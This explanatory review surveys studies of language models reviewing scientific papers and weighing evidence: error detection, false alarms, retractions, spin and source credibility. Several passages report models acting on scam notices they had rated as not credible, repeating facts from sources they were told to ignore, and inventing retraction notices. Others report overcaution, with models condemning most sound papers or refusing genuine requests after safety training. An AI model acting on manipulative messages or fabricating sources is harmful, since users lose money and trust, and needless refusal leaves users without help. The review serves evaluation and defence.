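The human result in the first study is much older than the models. It comes from an experiment published in 2008, in which Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomised trials. They sent the reports to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, with the original authors' names removed, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, and they found on average 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

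The lowest of those averages had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, so the reviewers must have differed a lot in skill or effort. Training doesn't seem to fix this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of training and feedback for reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied widely.

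A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has given Schroter's papers to 15 language models. Two news reports, one in Russian and one in Polish, describe the team's preprint. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, gives detection rates from 53% to 99%, compared with about 27% for the human reviewers. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers and up to 99% in a newer set.

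Schroter's papers and their errors have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. To guard against this, Rust's team built a newer set from randomised trials published in 2026, using the same 14 types of error. A model can't have memorised those trials, but it may have learned the error types from the 2008 study. Opus 5.5 did no worse on the new trials, so memory of the old papers probably explains little of its score.

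Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. As in other tests, a lenient judge could have raised the scores, but not enough to explain the best ones. Suppose Opus 5.5 had found only 27% of the errors in the 2008 papers. To score 96%, it would have needed credit for about 95% of the errors it missed. The weakest model, which scored 53%, would have needed credit for only about a third of its misses if it had also found 27%. If the 27% comes from the original scoring in 2008, different judges graded the human reviewers, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 should regrade the human reports.

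The human figure of 27% is slightly lower than 2.58 out of nine, which is 29%, possibly because it includes the minor errors. It is also for a single reviewer, whereas journals usually ask two or three. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, they would together find about 61%, or fewer if they tended to notice the same ones. That is more than the weakest model found but far less than the best model did. The models were also much faster, averaging 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper, whereas people spent nearly two hours in the *BMJ*'s trial of reviewer training.

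### Verdicts on published articles

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four current models, two proprietary and two with downloadable weights, on 200 articles that had already passed peer review. The articles were published in 2026 in 20 journals covering general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Each model wrote a peer-review report on every article, and 605 of the 800 reports (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

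The four models varied widely around that average. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles (35 of 200), and another did so for all 200. Given the average, the other two must have done so in 370 of their 400 combined reviews, or 92.5%. An author's result would therefore depend mainly on which model the editor chose.

Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, chosen to suit its field. The four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws, so the best did only slightly better than the weakest of the 15 models in Rust's study.

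Other studies have found models that are too generous. *All accept no reject* (2026) gave 137 manuscripts to six OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini approved more than 98% of them, while o3 and GPT-5 had acceptance rates close to the human rate of about 67%. A model can match the human rate while accepting different papers, and all six did very badly on accuracy, precision and recall.

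Some of this inconsistency arises because some models are consistently harsher than others. *Research Analysis* describes three AI reviewers whose average scores on a six-point scale were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. The highest and lowest scores for a paper differed by 2.4 points on average, only slightly more than the 1.9-point gap between the harshest and most generous reviewers' averages. A developer can correct for this by comparing each score with that model's own average.

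A model whose threshold for approval is badly set may still rank papers usefully. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used a three-sentence prompt to have GPT-4o, one of the models that approved nearly everything, rate papers from two finance conferences held in 2024. A paper whose score was one standard deviation higher had a 44% higher chance of appearing in a top-three finance journal within two years, after adjusting for the authors' reputation. All of the predictive value came from GPT-4o's ratings of correctness and exposition, and none from its ratings of originality and significance. Publication in a top journal is only a rough measure of quality.

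### Reviews that judges preferred

The third study had no answer key. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used drafts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review a paper before its author submits it to a journal. The collection has 124 drafts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. The service asks reviewers to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and help the author revise. It tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

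Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice. The first time, it received the same written guidelines as the human reviewers and had no web access. The second time, it received a prompt written for an AI reviewer and had web access, which it used to search about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 was the main judge. It first listed the topics that a review of each paper should cover, so that a review wasn't marked down for not discussing figures when the paper had none. It then compared Claude's review with the human one on those topics and rated each from 0 to 10. Claude's review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) counts 132 comparisons in which Claude's review won.

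Three former journal editors also compared reviews without knowing who had written them, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 comparisons, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the comparisons were independent, the true rate at which the editors prefer Claude's reviews could be from about 69% to 96%, so their preference was clear, though three people are a small panel.

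In this study, the "better" review is therefore the one that a model or an editor thought gave better advice to an author revising a draft. A reviewer could be rated better without finding the most serious flaw. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Claude's reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources. This is good evidence that the judges weren't simply rewarding reviews that were well written but wrong.

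King and Worthington didn't measure whether the advice improved the papers, or what would happen if journals switched to AI reviewers. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Li (2026) objects that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as their authors or reviewers had, so they couldn't judge how deep a review went. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts the result as a limited demonstration about improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor.

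### Why the results differ

| | Rust's team | Hamroun | King and Worthington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Trials with planted errors of 14 types | 200 published articles, with and without one planted flaw | 124 unpublished drafts |
| Human comparison | 607 *BMJ* reviewers, 2008 | None on the same versions | 134 paid reviews |
| Main measure | Share of errors found | Verdict, and share of flaws found | Which review a judge prefers |
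| Result | 53% to 99%, against 27% | 75.6% harsh verdicts; 17.0% to 60.5% of flaws | Model preferred in 87% to 100% of pairs |

The kind of paper, the task or the scoring must explain part of the gap, because newer models can't explain all of it. Rust's group included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which found 94% of the errors, and models that strong would probably have done better than 60.5% on Hamroun's articles. But Hamroun also used current models, and at least one of them found only 17.0%, about a third as much as the weakest of Rust's 15. King and Worthington got their result with Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5.

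The clearest difference is the number of errors. A trial report with 14 errors gives a reviewer many chances to become suspicious, and each error found is a reason to read the rest more carefully. The errors were also standard ones. Гоменюк mentions biased allocation to groups, the assessment of the treatment's effect, and ethical approval, all of which a reader can check with a general checklist for trials. Each article in Hamroun's study had only one flaw, which was specific to the field. Finding it may have required more specialist knowledge, although the errors in Schroter's study weren't obvious either, since most reviewers missed most of them.

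The prompt probably matters too, but its effect is hard to measure from these three studies. Hamroun asked for a peer-review report, and says the output depends on framing as well as on the model. Neither news report on Rust's preprint gives the prompt. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, detailed instructions more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate in astrophysics. The comparison with humans may also be unequal. Schroter's reviewers didn't know that the papers contained planted errors, so a model asked to look for errors had an advantage.

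Longer reviews have more chances of matching an answer key, and more chances of being wrong. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) compared its own reviewing system with two others on 78 papers:

| System | Points per review | Precision | Right points, about | Wrong points, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
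| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The last two columns are products of the first two figures. OpenAIReview makes more than twice as many correct points as CMU's system but nearly 40 times as many wrong ones. A test of recall would favour OpenAIReview, but an author who has to answer every point would probably prefer CMU's system. Li complains about this burden in ordinary peer review, where authors must reply to each comment, and describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. rapidPeer asked for comprehensive advice and required no replies, so its rules suited a thorough model.

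The choice of judge affects the third study most. Its judge, GPT-5.5, comes from a different company than Claude, but Li cites work by Baumann and colleagues that criticises this kind of comparison because AI models reason similarly. King and Worthington tested for one form of this bias by rewriting the human reviews in Claude's style. This removes the effect of any preference for that style, but GPT-5.5 also chose the topics, and both models may give weight to the same ones.

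Comparisons with human judges give mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. They also cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, where the human reviews raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, a preliminary study of five submissions to a journal, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues found that editors rated the models' reviews higher on several items. In a study at CMU, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, a much closer result than King and Worthington's.

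Authors are also divided. In one study that Li describes, they rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to each of about 23,000 papers, and in a survey afterwards, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. But they said the AI reviews' main weaknesses were poor judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. These would explain how an AI review could please an author with its detail and still recommend major revision of a good paper.

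A model that made the same 15 standard criticisms of every paper and always recommended major revision could produce all three October results. In a trial with 14 standard errors, its criticisms might cover 12, giving it a recall of 86%. In articles with one unusual flaw each, they might cover the flaw one time in five. An editor who wants thorough advice might still choose its review over a two-page human one. Real models do read the papers, as the low rate of incorrect claims in Claude's reviews shows. But the example illustrates how a model with high recall can still judge sound papers very poorly.

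### How often models condemn sound papers

The false-alarm rate, the share of sound papers wrongly marked as flawed, measures that judgement directly. Hamroun uses specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Rust's team can't calculate either figure because all its papers contain errors. King and Worthington counted incorrect claims within reviews, which is closer to precision. A review could make 19 correct minor points about a sound paper and one false claim that its conclusion is worthless. Only one claim in 20 would be wrong, but the paper would still count as a false alarm.

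Of the three, only Hamroun comes close to measuring the false-alarm rate. The rate averaged 75.6%, assuming that all 200 published articles were sound and that a recommendation of major revision or rejection counts as marking a paper as flawed.

The first assumption is certainly too generous. Peer reviewers miss errors, as Schroter's experiment shows, and *To Err Is Human* (2025), which uses a language model to count mistakes in published AI papers, points to reviewers' heavy workloads as one reason. But flawed articles can't explain most of Hamroun's result. Let s be the share of the articles that are seriously flawed and F the share that the models condemned. The false-alarm rate is lowest if the models condemned every flawed article, and then it is

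(F − s) / (1 − s)

With F at 75.6% and s at 10%, the false-alarm rate is at least 73%. Even if 40% of the articles were seriously flawed, it would be at least 59%. The model that gave all 200 articles harsh verdicts has a false-alarm rate of 100%, as long as at least one article was sound. The bound is little help for the most lenient model, because its 35 harsh verdicts could all be right or all be wrong.

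The second assumption is more doubtful. Human reviewers often ask for major revision of papers that end up in good journals, for many reasons, including unclear writing and a wish for one more experiment. Hamroun had no human reviews of the finished articles to compare with the models' verdicts. People who didn't know that *Nature* had published the articles might also have asked for changes to most of them. A request for major revision is therefore a poor substitute for a claim that the methods can't support the conclusion.

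Thelwall asked models more directly whether articles from eight MDPI journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% in six of the journals. The lowest rate in the table was 58%, for *Humanities*, where GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek R1 70B both reported clear errors in that share of the articles they gave a usable answer for. A check of 30 articles found only two where the claimed error was plausible, and those were too complex to be sure about. The sample is small, and these open models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, the check supports the view that the high rates were mostly due to mistakes by the models rather than errors in the articles.

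A high false-alarm rate can cancel out the benefit of high recall. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed papers and 75% of sound ones, while a human reviewer flags 30% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. The model finds three times as many flawed papers, but it is only 1.2 times as likely to flag a flawed paper as a sound one (0.90 / 0.75), while the human is three times as likely (0.30 / 0.10). A flag from the human therefore gives an editor more reason for concern. To compare the two fairly, the developer should make the model stricter, for example by counting only criticisms it rates as fatal, until it flags 10% of sound papers. The model is better if it still flags more than 30% of the flawed ones.

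### What would settle it

There is strong evidence that models can find errors better than human reviewers. Even the weakest of Rust's 15 models beat the average *BMJ* reviewer on the same papers, and Opus 5.5's lead was too large to be explained by lenient grading or memorised papers. King and Worthington also report that Claude made fewer false claims than well-paid experts, which is evidence against the idea that models find errors only by criticising everything.

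One objection is that both studies rewarded long lists of criticisms and gave reviewers no reason to pass a paper. When Hamroun's models had to judge articles overall, three of the four gave nearly every article a negative verdict, and all four missed a substantial share of the flaws. Гоменюк also cautions that an error in an article doesn't prove a fundamental mistake in the underlying study. On present evidence, a developer can reasonably use a leading model to suggest possible errors in a trial report, but shouldn't rely on its overall verdict to decide whether the trial is sound.

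A decisive comparison would start with recent papers. Because publication alone doesn't show that a paper is sound, independent experts would check each one's registry entry, rerun its analysis on the original data and correct any mistakes they found. The testers would then make a second copy of each paper with one serious flaw, such as the missing comparison in the supplement trial. They would also make harmless edits to the sound copy, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which copy was flawed. Each reviewer, human or model, would see only one copy of each paper.

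People and models would need the same instructions, the same limit on the number of criticisms and the same access to protocols and the web. One group should get an ordinary request for a review and another a request to look for errors, because the results may differ. Each reviewer would also say whether the methods can support the main conclusion, separately from any recommendation to the editor. The human group should include paid experts as well as ordinary journal reviewers, with results for individuals and for panels of two or three. Experts who don't know who or what wrote a review would decide whether it identified the planted flaw and check its other criticisms.

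The number of sound papers matters as much as the number of flawed ones. A test needs about 200 sound papers for each group of reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are enough if both groups review the same papers and tend to raise false alarms on the same ones. Hamroun's 200 articles would be about the right number if experts had first established which were sound.

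Such a test would still not show whether a review improves a paper, which King and Worthington did not measure. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect ordinary review cycles, in which authors have to answer every comment. A journal could study this by randomly assigning submissions to human or AI review, letting the authors revise, and having experts count the serious flaws in the final versions. The experts should also count the sound analyses that authors made worse to satisfy a mistaken criticism.

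## Making the appraisal change what the model answers

A model that can find a paper's flaws may still repeat its conclusion when a user asks an ordinary question. Researchers have measured this gap with retracted papers, overstated abstracts and false messages. Software can easily look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but that doesn't catch flawed papers that haven't been retracted. Two studies found that asking a model to appraise the evidence before it answers or acts reduced the problem but left much of it.

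### Retracted claims in ordinary answers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues collected 217 articles that journals had retracted, corrected or flagged, or that had drawn serious public criticism. They chose articles widely covered in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because a model is most likely to have learned about those retractions. In September 2024 they gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it 30 times to rate the article on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment.

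None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Only eight of the articles first drew serious concern after the model's training data ended, so timing doesn't explain these results. The model did react to retraction notices it received directly. The researchers accidentally submitted two in place of abstracts, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars.

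The researchers then turned 61 retracted findings into plain statements, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. About two thirds of the answers were positive, and only 1% called the statement false. The model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. It was more careful about some health controversies and consistently doubted three statements about COVID-19.

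A retracted claim can still be true, and the researchers didn't ask about claims from sound papers for comparison, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show whether the model trusted retracted claims any less than others.

In 2026, Thelwall directly asked three open models without web search whether 161 of the same high-profile articles had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B answered that 82% had not been retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. All three recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas chance would have produced less than one such match, so the models did have some information about retractions. But they often justified a "no" by pointing out that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were looking for the answer in the text they were given.

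Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 other articles. Given the full texts, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). At that rate, a model would wrongly flag few sound papers, but retractions are also rare. If 0.2% of articles were retracted and the models recognised 15% of those, their average here, only about one "retracted" answer in five would be right. Some of the false claims included a detailed but invented retraction notice.

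Part of the problem may lie in the training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. It estimated that peS2o contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for 79%, so a model trained only on peS2o could not know about most of these retractions. News sites and blogs discuss famous retractions, but Thelwall's models still missed most of those.

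The two examples from McIntosh and Agrawal suggest that ChatGPT still had the problem in October 2026, when it recommended the retracted TIGIT paper as the "one authoritative citation".

### Why a retraction status is not an appraisal

A model can memorise that a journal has retracted a paper, or read it in a database, without understanding anything about the study. Thelwall's three models almost never called an unretracted article retracted, yet they reported clear errors in most of those articles. When they recognised a retraction, their explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma 3 27B gave data fabrication as a reason for the retraction of a paper on near-ambient superconductivity, but the journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

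The right answer also depends on the reason for the retraction. If a journal retracts a sound trial because it printed the trial twice, a model can keep the conclusion and cite the other copy. If the journal retracts a trial because its analysis was wrong, the model should stop using it as evidence.

A retraction concerns one paper, whereas an understanding of the flaw carries over to others, including those that no journal has retracted.

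### Spin and weak trials

Even when a model recognises a flaw, the flaw may not affect its conclusions. The clearest evidence comes from studies of spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The conclusion of the supplement abstract is an example of spin.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes but described the treatment favourably. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, of about the same length. Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 models and asked whether each contained spin and how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

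The models identified spin correctly 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97% of the time. But the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for cancer experts in the earlier study. Even models that were good at detecting spin were more susceptible to it than the experts. When the models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old's reading level, three model judges still rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the original had contained spin.

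A perfect reader might not rate both versions exactly the same, because some neutral versions include extra results, such as death rates. These extra results can't explain much of the gap, since the experts rated the same abstracts.

Yun and colleagues then tried to make the models use what they could detect:

| Prompt | Extra points for the abstract with spin |
|---|---|
| Benefit question only | 3.38 |
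| With the model's own earlier spin verdict | 2.59 |
| With the correct spin label | 1.94 |
| Detect spin first, then rate the benefit in the same answer | 1.14 |
| Cancer experts, for comparison | 0.71 |

For example, GPT-4o Mini rated an addition to a cervical examination at 7 when the abstract emphasised a favourable subgroup, and at 3 when it gave the overall result. When the model was asked to check for spin first, its ratings were 4 and 2. Surprisingly, this prompt worked better than supplying the correct label. Working through the abstract may matter more than being given the label, although a model could also narrow the gap between the two ratings by rating everything low.

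The results were less encouraging on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The correct label cut the gap from 1.99 to 1.05, but the model's own verdict left it at 2.00, and detecting spin first helped less than on the first set. GPT-4o had written the neutral versions of these abstracts, so they may have been less carefully matched. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

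Models also struggle to discount weak trials. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the trials behind each conclusion. The models had to choose whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, the effect was uncertain, or the data were insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct. Accuracy fell as the reviewers' certainty in the evidence fell, and the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Instructing them to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence didn't change the pattern.

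Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every source agreed with the review and 41% where none did. They take this as a sign that models aren't sceptical enough. But they also used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each source agreed. When a question has only one source, "agreement" therefore mostly means that the same model had already answered correctly, which exaggerates the difference.

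*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took the same questions to an extreme by replacing the treatment in each set of trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a dangerous substance, while leaving the numbers unchanged. When models weren't shown the trials, they were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the absurd treatments. When shown the trials, nine models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. A prompt encouraging scepticism helped only a little. Even with it, no model answered "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the substituted treatments than for the original ones. In some of their reasoning, models pointed out the problem and then explained it away, as when one suggested that a SIM card might be some kind of "space-occupying material".

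Users who ask about a treatment usually want to know whether it works. A model might reasonably treat such a swap as a test of reading comprehension, but its answer can then match the source perfectly without telling them whether the treatment works.

### Looking up the status

Retraction lookup is the simplest remedy. The system looks up the DOI of each paper it retrieves in the Retraction Watch Database and fetches the notice if there is a match. It gives the model the notice along with the paper, so the answer can take the reason for the retraction into account. Ordinary code can mark the citation as retracted, so the system doesn't have to rely on the model to remember. If a paper has no DOI, the system should record its status as unknown, since a failed search doesn't show that the paper is in good standing.

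Good data on retractions are available. Gracia found that OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. Current models also seem able to use information about whether a text has been retracted or corrected. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. This task is easier than answering a medical question, because the prompt asks which version applies and the label practically gives the answer.

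Real search tools often fail to include a paper's retraction status in their answers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the blogger aarontay tried several tools on two retracted papers from 2020, one famous and one obscure. AI2 Scholar QA reported the famous retraction but missed the obscure one. Undermind did the reverse, apparently because its record for the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Gemini's Deep Research tools, which search the general web, found both retractions. Some tools labelled a paper as retracted in their search results and then summarised it without mentioning the retraction.

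Uploaded files are harder. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both summarised an uploaded copy of the obscure paper without a warning, even when each page carried a large retraction stamp. These were single trials with models from 2025, but whatever the model, software can extract the DOI from the file and check it before the model starts.

### Leaving papers out or ranking them lower

A search tool can also leave retracted papers out of its results, as Scopus AI does. This works well for a question such as whether a supplement improves memory, because a retracted trial should not affect the answer. It works less well when a user asks about a retracted paper itself, because the tool can't report the retraction. aarontay therefore recommends filtering by default, with an option to retrieve retracted papers and pass their retraction notices to the model.

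Ranking retracted papers lower is a compromise. aarontay suspects that some tools do this, since SciSpace returned the obscure paper only after filters for year and journal had removed nearly everything else. Ranking these papers lower protects less well than excluding them, because a retracted paper with many citations or a closely matching title may still reach the top.

Excluding a paper from search results has the same limit as removing it from training data: papers that cite it can still repeat its claim. If the search returns nothing else, the model may answer from memory, leaving the user no source to check. The system should therefore notify the model when it finds no usable evidence.

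### Credibility scores on retrieved passages

Most flawed papers have not been retracted, so a developer needs a way to give the model a finer judgement than whether a paper was retracted. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed credibility-aware generation, which labels each retrieved passage as having high, medium or low credibility. Instead of a question x and only the passages d₁, d₂ and so on, the model receives x and the pairs (c₁, d₁), (c₂, d₂) and so on, where cᵢ is the credibility of passage dᵢ.

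Pan and colleagues found that labels alone didn't work reliably with the models of the time, so they trained models to use them. They labelled the passages in existing question-and-answer datasets by how relevant they were to the question. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled passages and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. The team fine-tuned small models to produce these explanations.

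| Input | LLaMA 2 7B, questions that need several documents | Mistral 7B, news quiz with 75% fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 31.2% | 20.4% |
| Passages with labels, no special training | 17.6% | 31.5% |
| Passages with labels, after training | 57.8% | 61.3% |

The news quiz is the more relevant result, because the models had trained only on relevance labels and still learned to prefer reliable articles. Label accuracy matters a great deal. On one set of difficult questions, the trained 7B model scored 34.0% with automatic labels and 62.6% with perfect ones.

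Pan and colleagues argue that labelling weak passages is better than discarding them, since a passage labelled weak by mistake may contain something useful. On questions that need several documents, their model trained with labels scored 57.8%. A LLaMA 2 7B model trained on the same training questions without labels, and tested with the weak passages removed, scored 35.4%. But the model trained with labels had also learned from written explanations, so keeping the passages may account for only part of the difference.

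For appraisal, the main weakness is the definition of credibility. Pan and colleagues combined relevance R, age T and source reliability S as

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

where R and S run from 1 to 3 and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The supplement trial answers the question directly, so R = 3. If it is recent and comes from a respectable journal, T subtracts nothing and S = 3, so the trial gets the highest credibility. A developer could replace S with the result of an appraisal. An unsupported conclusion would give a value of 1, and because the formula takes the minimum, the trial's credibility would fall to 1 however relevant it was. RoB 2 similarly lets the worst domain decide.

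Labels also have to compete with a model's tendency to repeat whatever is in its input. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured this with invented facts about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. They placed the facts in documents written in the style of sources from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, each with a web address, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the share of answers in which each model failed, across the different sources:

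| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only relevant source is unreliable | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Prefer a reliable source that contradicts an unreliable one | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep unreliable facts out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When asked, the models could identify the better source. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan-fiction story wasn't factual, then included the story's invented grant programme in the summary.

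In the first two rows, models did far better when a reliable source contradicted the unreliable one than when they had only the unreliable one. This matters for medical questions because a search on the supplement might return only the flawed trial, the situation in which the models did worst. The system should therefore look for other trials, reviews and critical letters before it answers, and it must be allowed to answer "no good evidence" when it finds none. However, the SMeL Test varied the type of source, and two trials in the same journal may differ greatly in quality without any sign of it in their web addresses.

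### Distrusting a message and acting on it

The same gap appears when models take actions. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords and announcements of changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars.

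When models rated a false notice's credibility at 3 or lower, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered credibility ratings by about one point but cut harmful actions by less than five percentage points. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. As with spin, asking for a judgement first made the models behave better, so a test that always does this will make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

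A short warning about misinformation cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on 249 false notices, with refusals as the target, and 249 genuine ones, with the correct action as the target. A control version trained only on genuine notices. They tested both on 204 real scam messages and false claims, and on 203 genuine requests, with the rating step in place:

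| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful actions | Correct genuine actions | Gemma 2 9B: harmful actions | Correct genuine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 97.5% | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| False and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 83.9% |

Without the genuine notices, every target would have been a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse everything without reading. The genuine notices penalize that strategy. The experiment doesn't show how much they helped, because Kanaan and colleagues didn't train a version on false notices alone. Training only on genuine notices made both models more willing to follow false ones. Even with both kinds, Gemma refused more genuine requests than before.

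The protection was weaker without the rating step, with Llama carrying out 70.9% of harmful actions and Gemma 43.8%. Llama's results varied so much between training runs that its improvement over the control could be due to chance. The models had apparently learned to act on a judgement they had just written down more than to make one unprompted.

### Answers that state the quality of their evidence

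A user who asks "does the supplement improve memory?" hasn't asked for an appraisal. If the only evidence is the supplement trial, a poor answer would be:

> Yes. In a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, people who took the supplement for six weeks improved significantly on a memory test, while people who took a placebo did not.

The second sentence accurately summarises the abstract, so a check that compares the answer with its source would find little wrong, even though the "yes" doesn't follow from that summary. Adding "but the trial was small" wouldn't fix this, because the answer would still claim an effect and would mention a lesser problem instead of the main one.

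A good answer would be:

> There is no good evidence that it does. The only available trial had 40 participants, and the researchers never compared the supplement group's improvement with the placebo group's. A rough estimate from their figures suggests the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also contains an impossible average and leaves out the 12-week result that the researchers registered as their main outcome. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, and a larger trial that reports its planned result could change this answer.

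The first sentence states the conclusion only as strongly as the evidence supports, so a user who stops there isn't misled. The flaw that undermines the conclusion comes before the others. The answer also avoids the opposite mistake of claiming that the supplement doesn't work.

Developers can train a model to answer like this, although none of the studies above did exactly this. Pan and colleagues came closest, with target explanations that mention the credibility of each passage. Cochrane reviews are a good source of training examples because they pair a question and its trials with a conclusion and often a GRADE rating of certainty. The wording of the target answer would range from firm for high certainty to cautious for low certainty. The questions should sound like ones ordinary users ask and shouldn't mention study quality, or the model may learn to be careful only when asked about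 quality.

The training set also needs sound trials. A developer could write a corrected version of the supplement trial, in which the researchers compare the groups and find a clear difference at the registered time. The right answer is then a qualified yes. If the developer scores each answer separately, a model that always answers "no good evidence" gets half of them right. If the model earns a point only when it answers correctly on both versions, it earns nothing by always giving the same answer.

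Pairs that differ only in spin are also useful, but the model's answer should be the same for both versions. A model that ignored the trial completely would pass this test, and one that reacted to any change in wording might pass the test where the answer should change. To pass both, a model would have to respond to the methods and results, not to how the researchers describe them.

The developer should also ask each question without providing the paper, because a model that learned the claim in training may still answer "yes" from memory.

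## Screening the published literature

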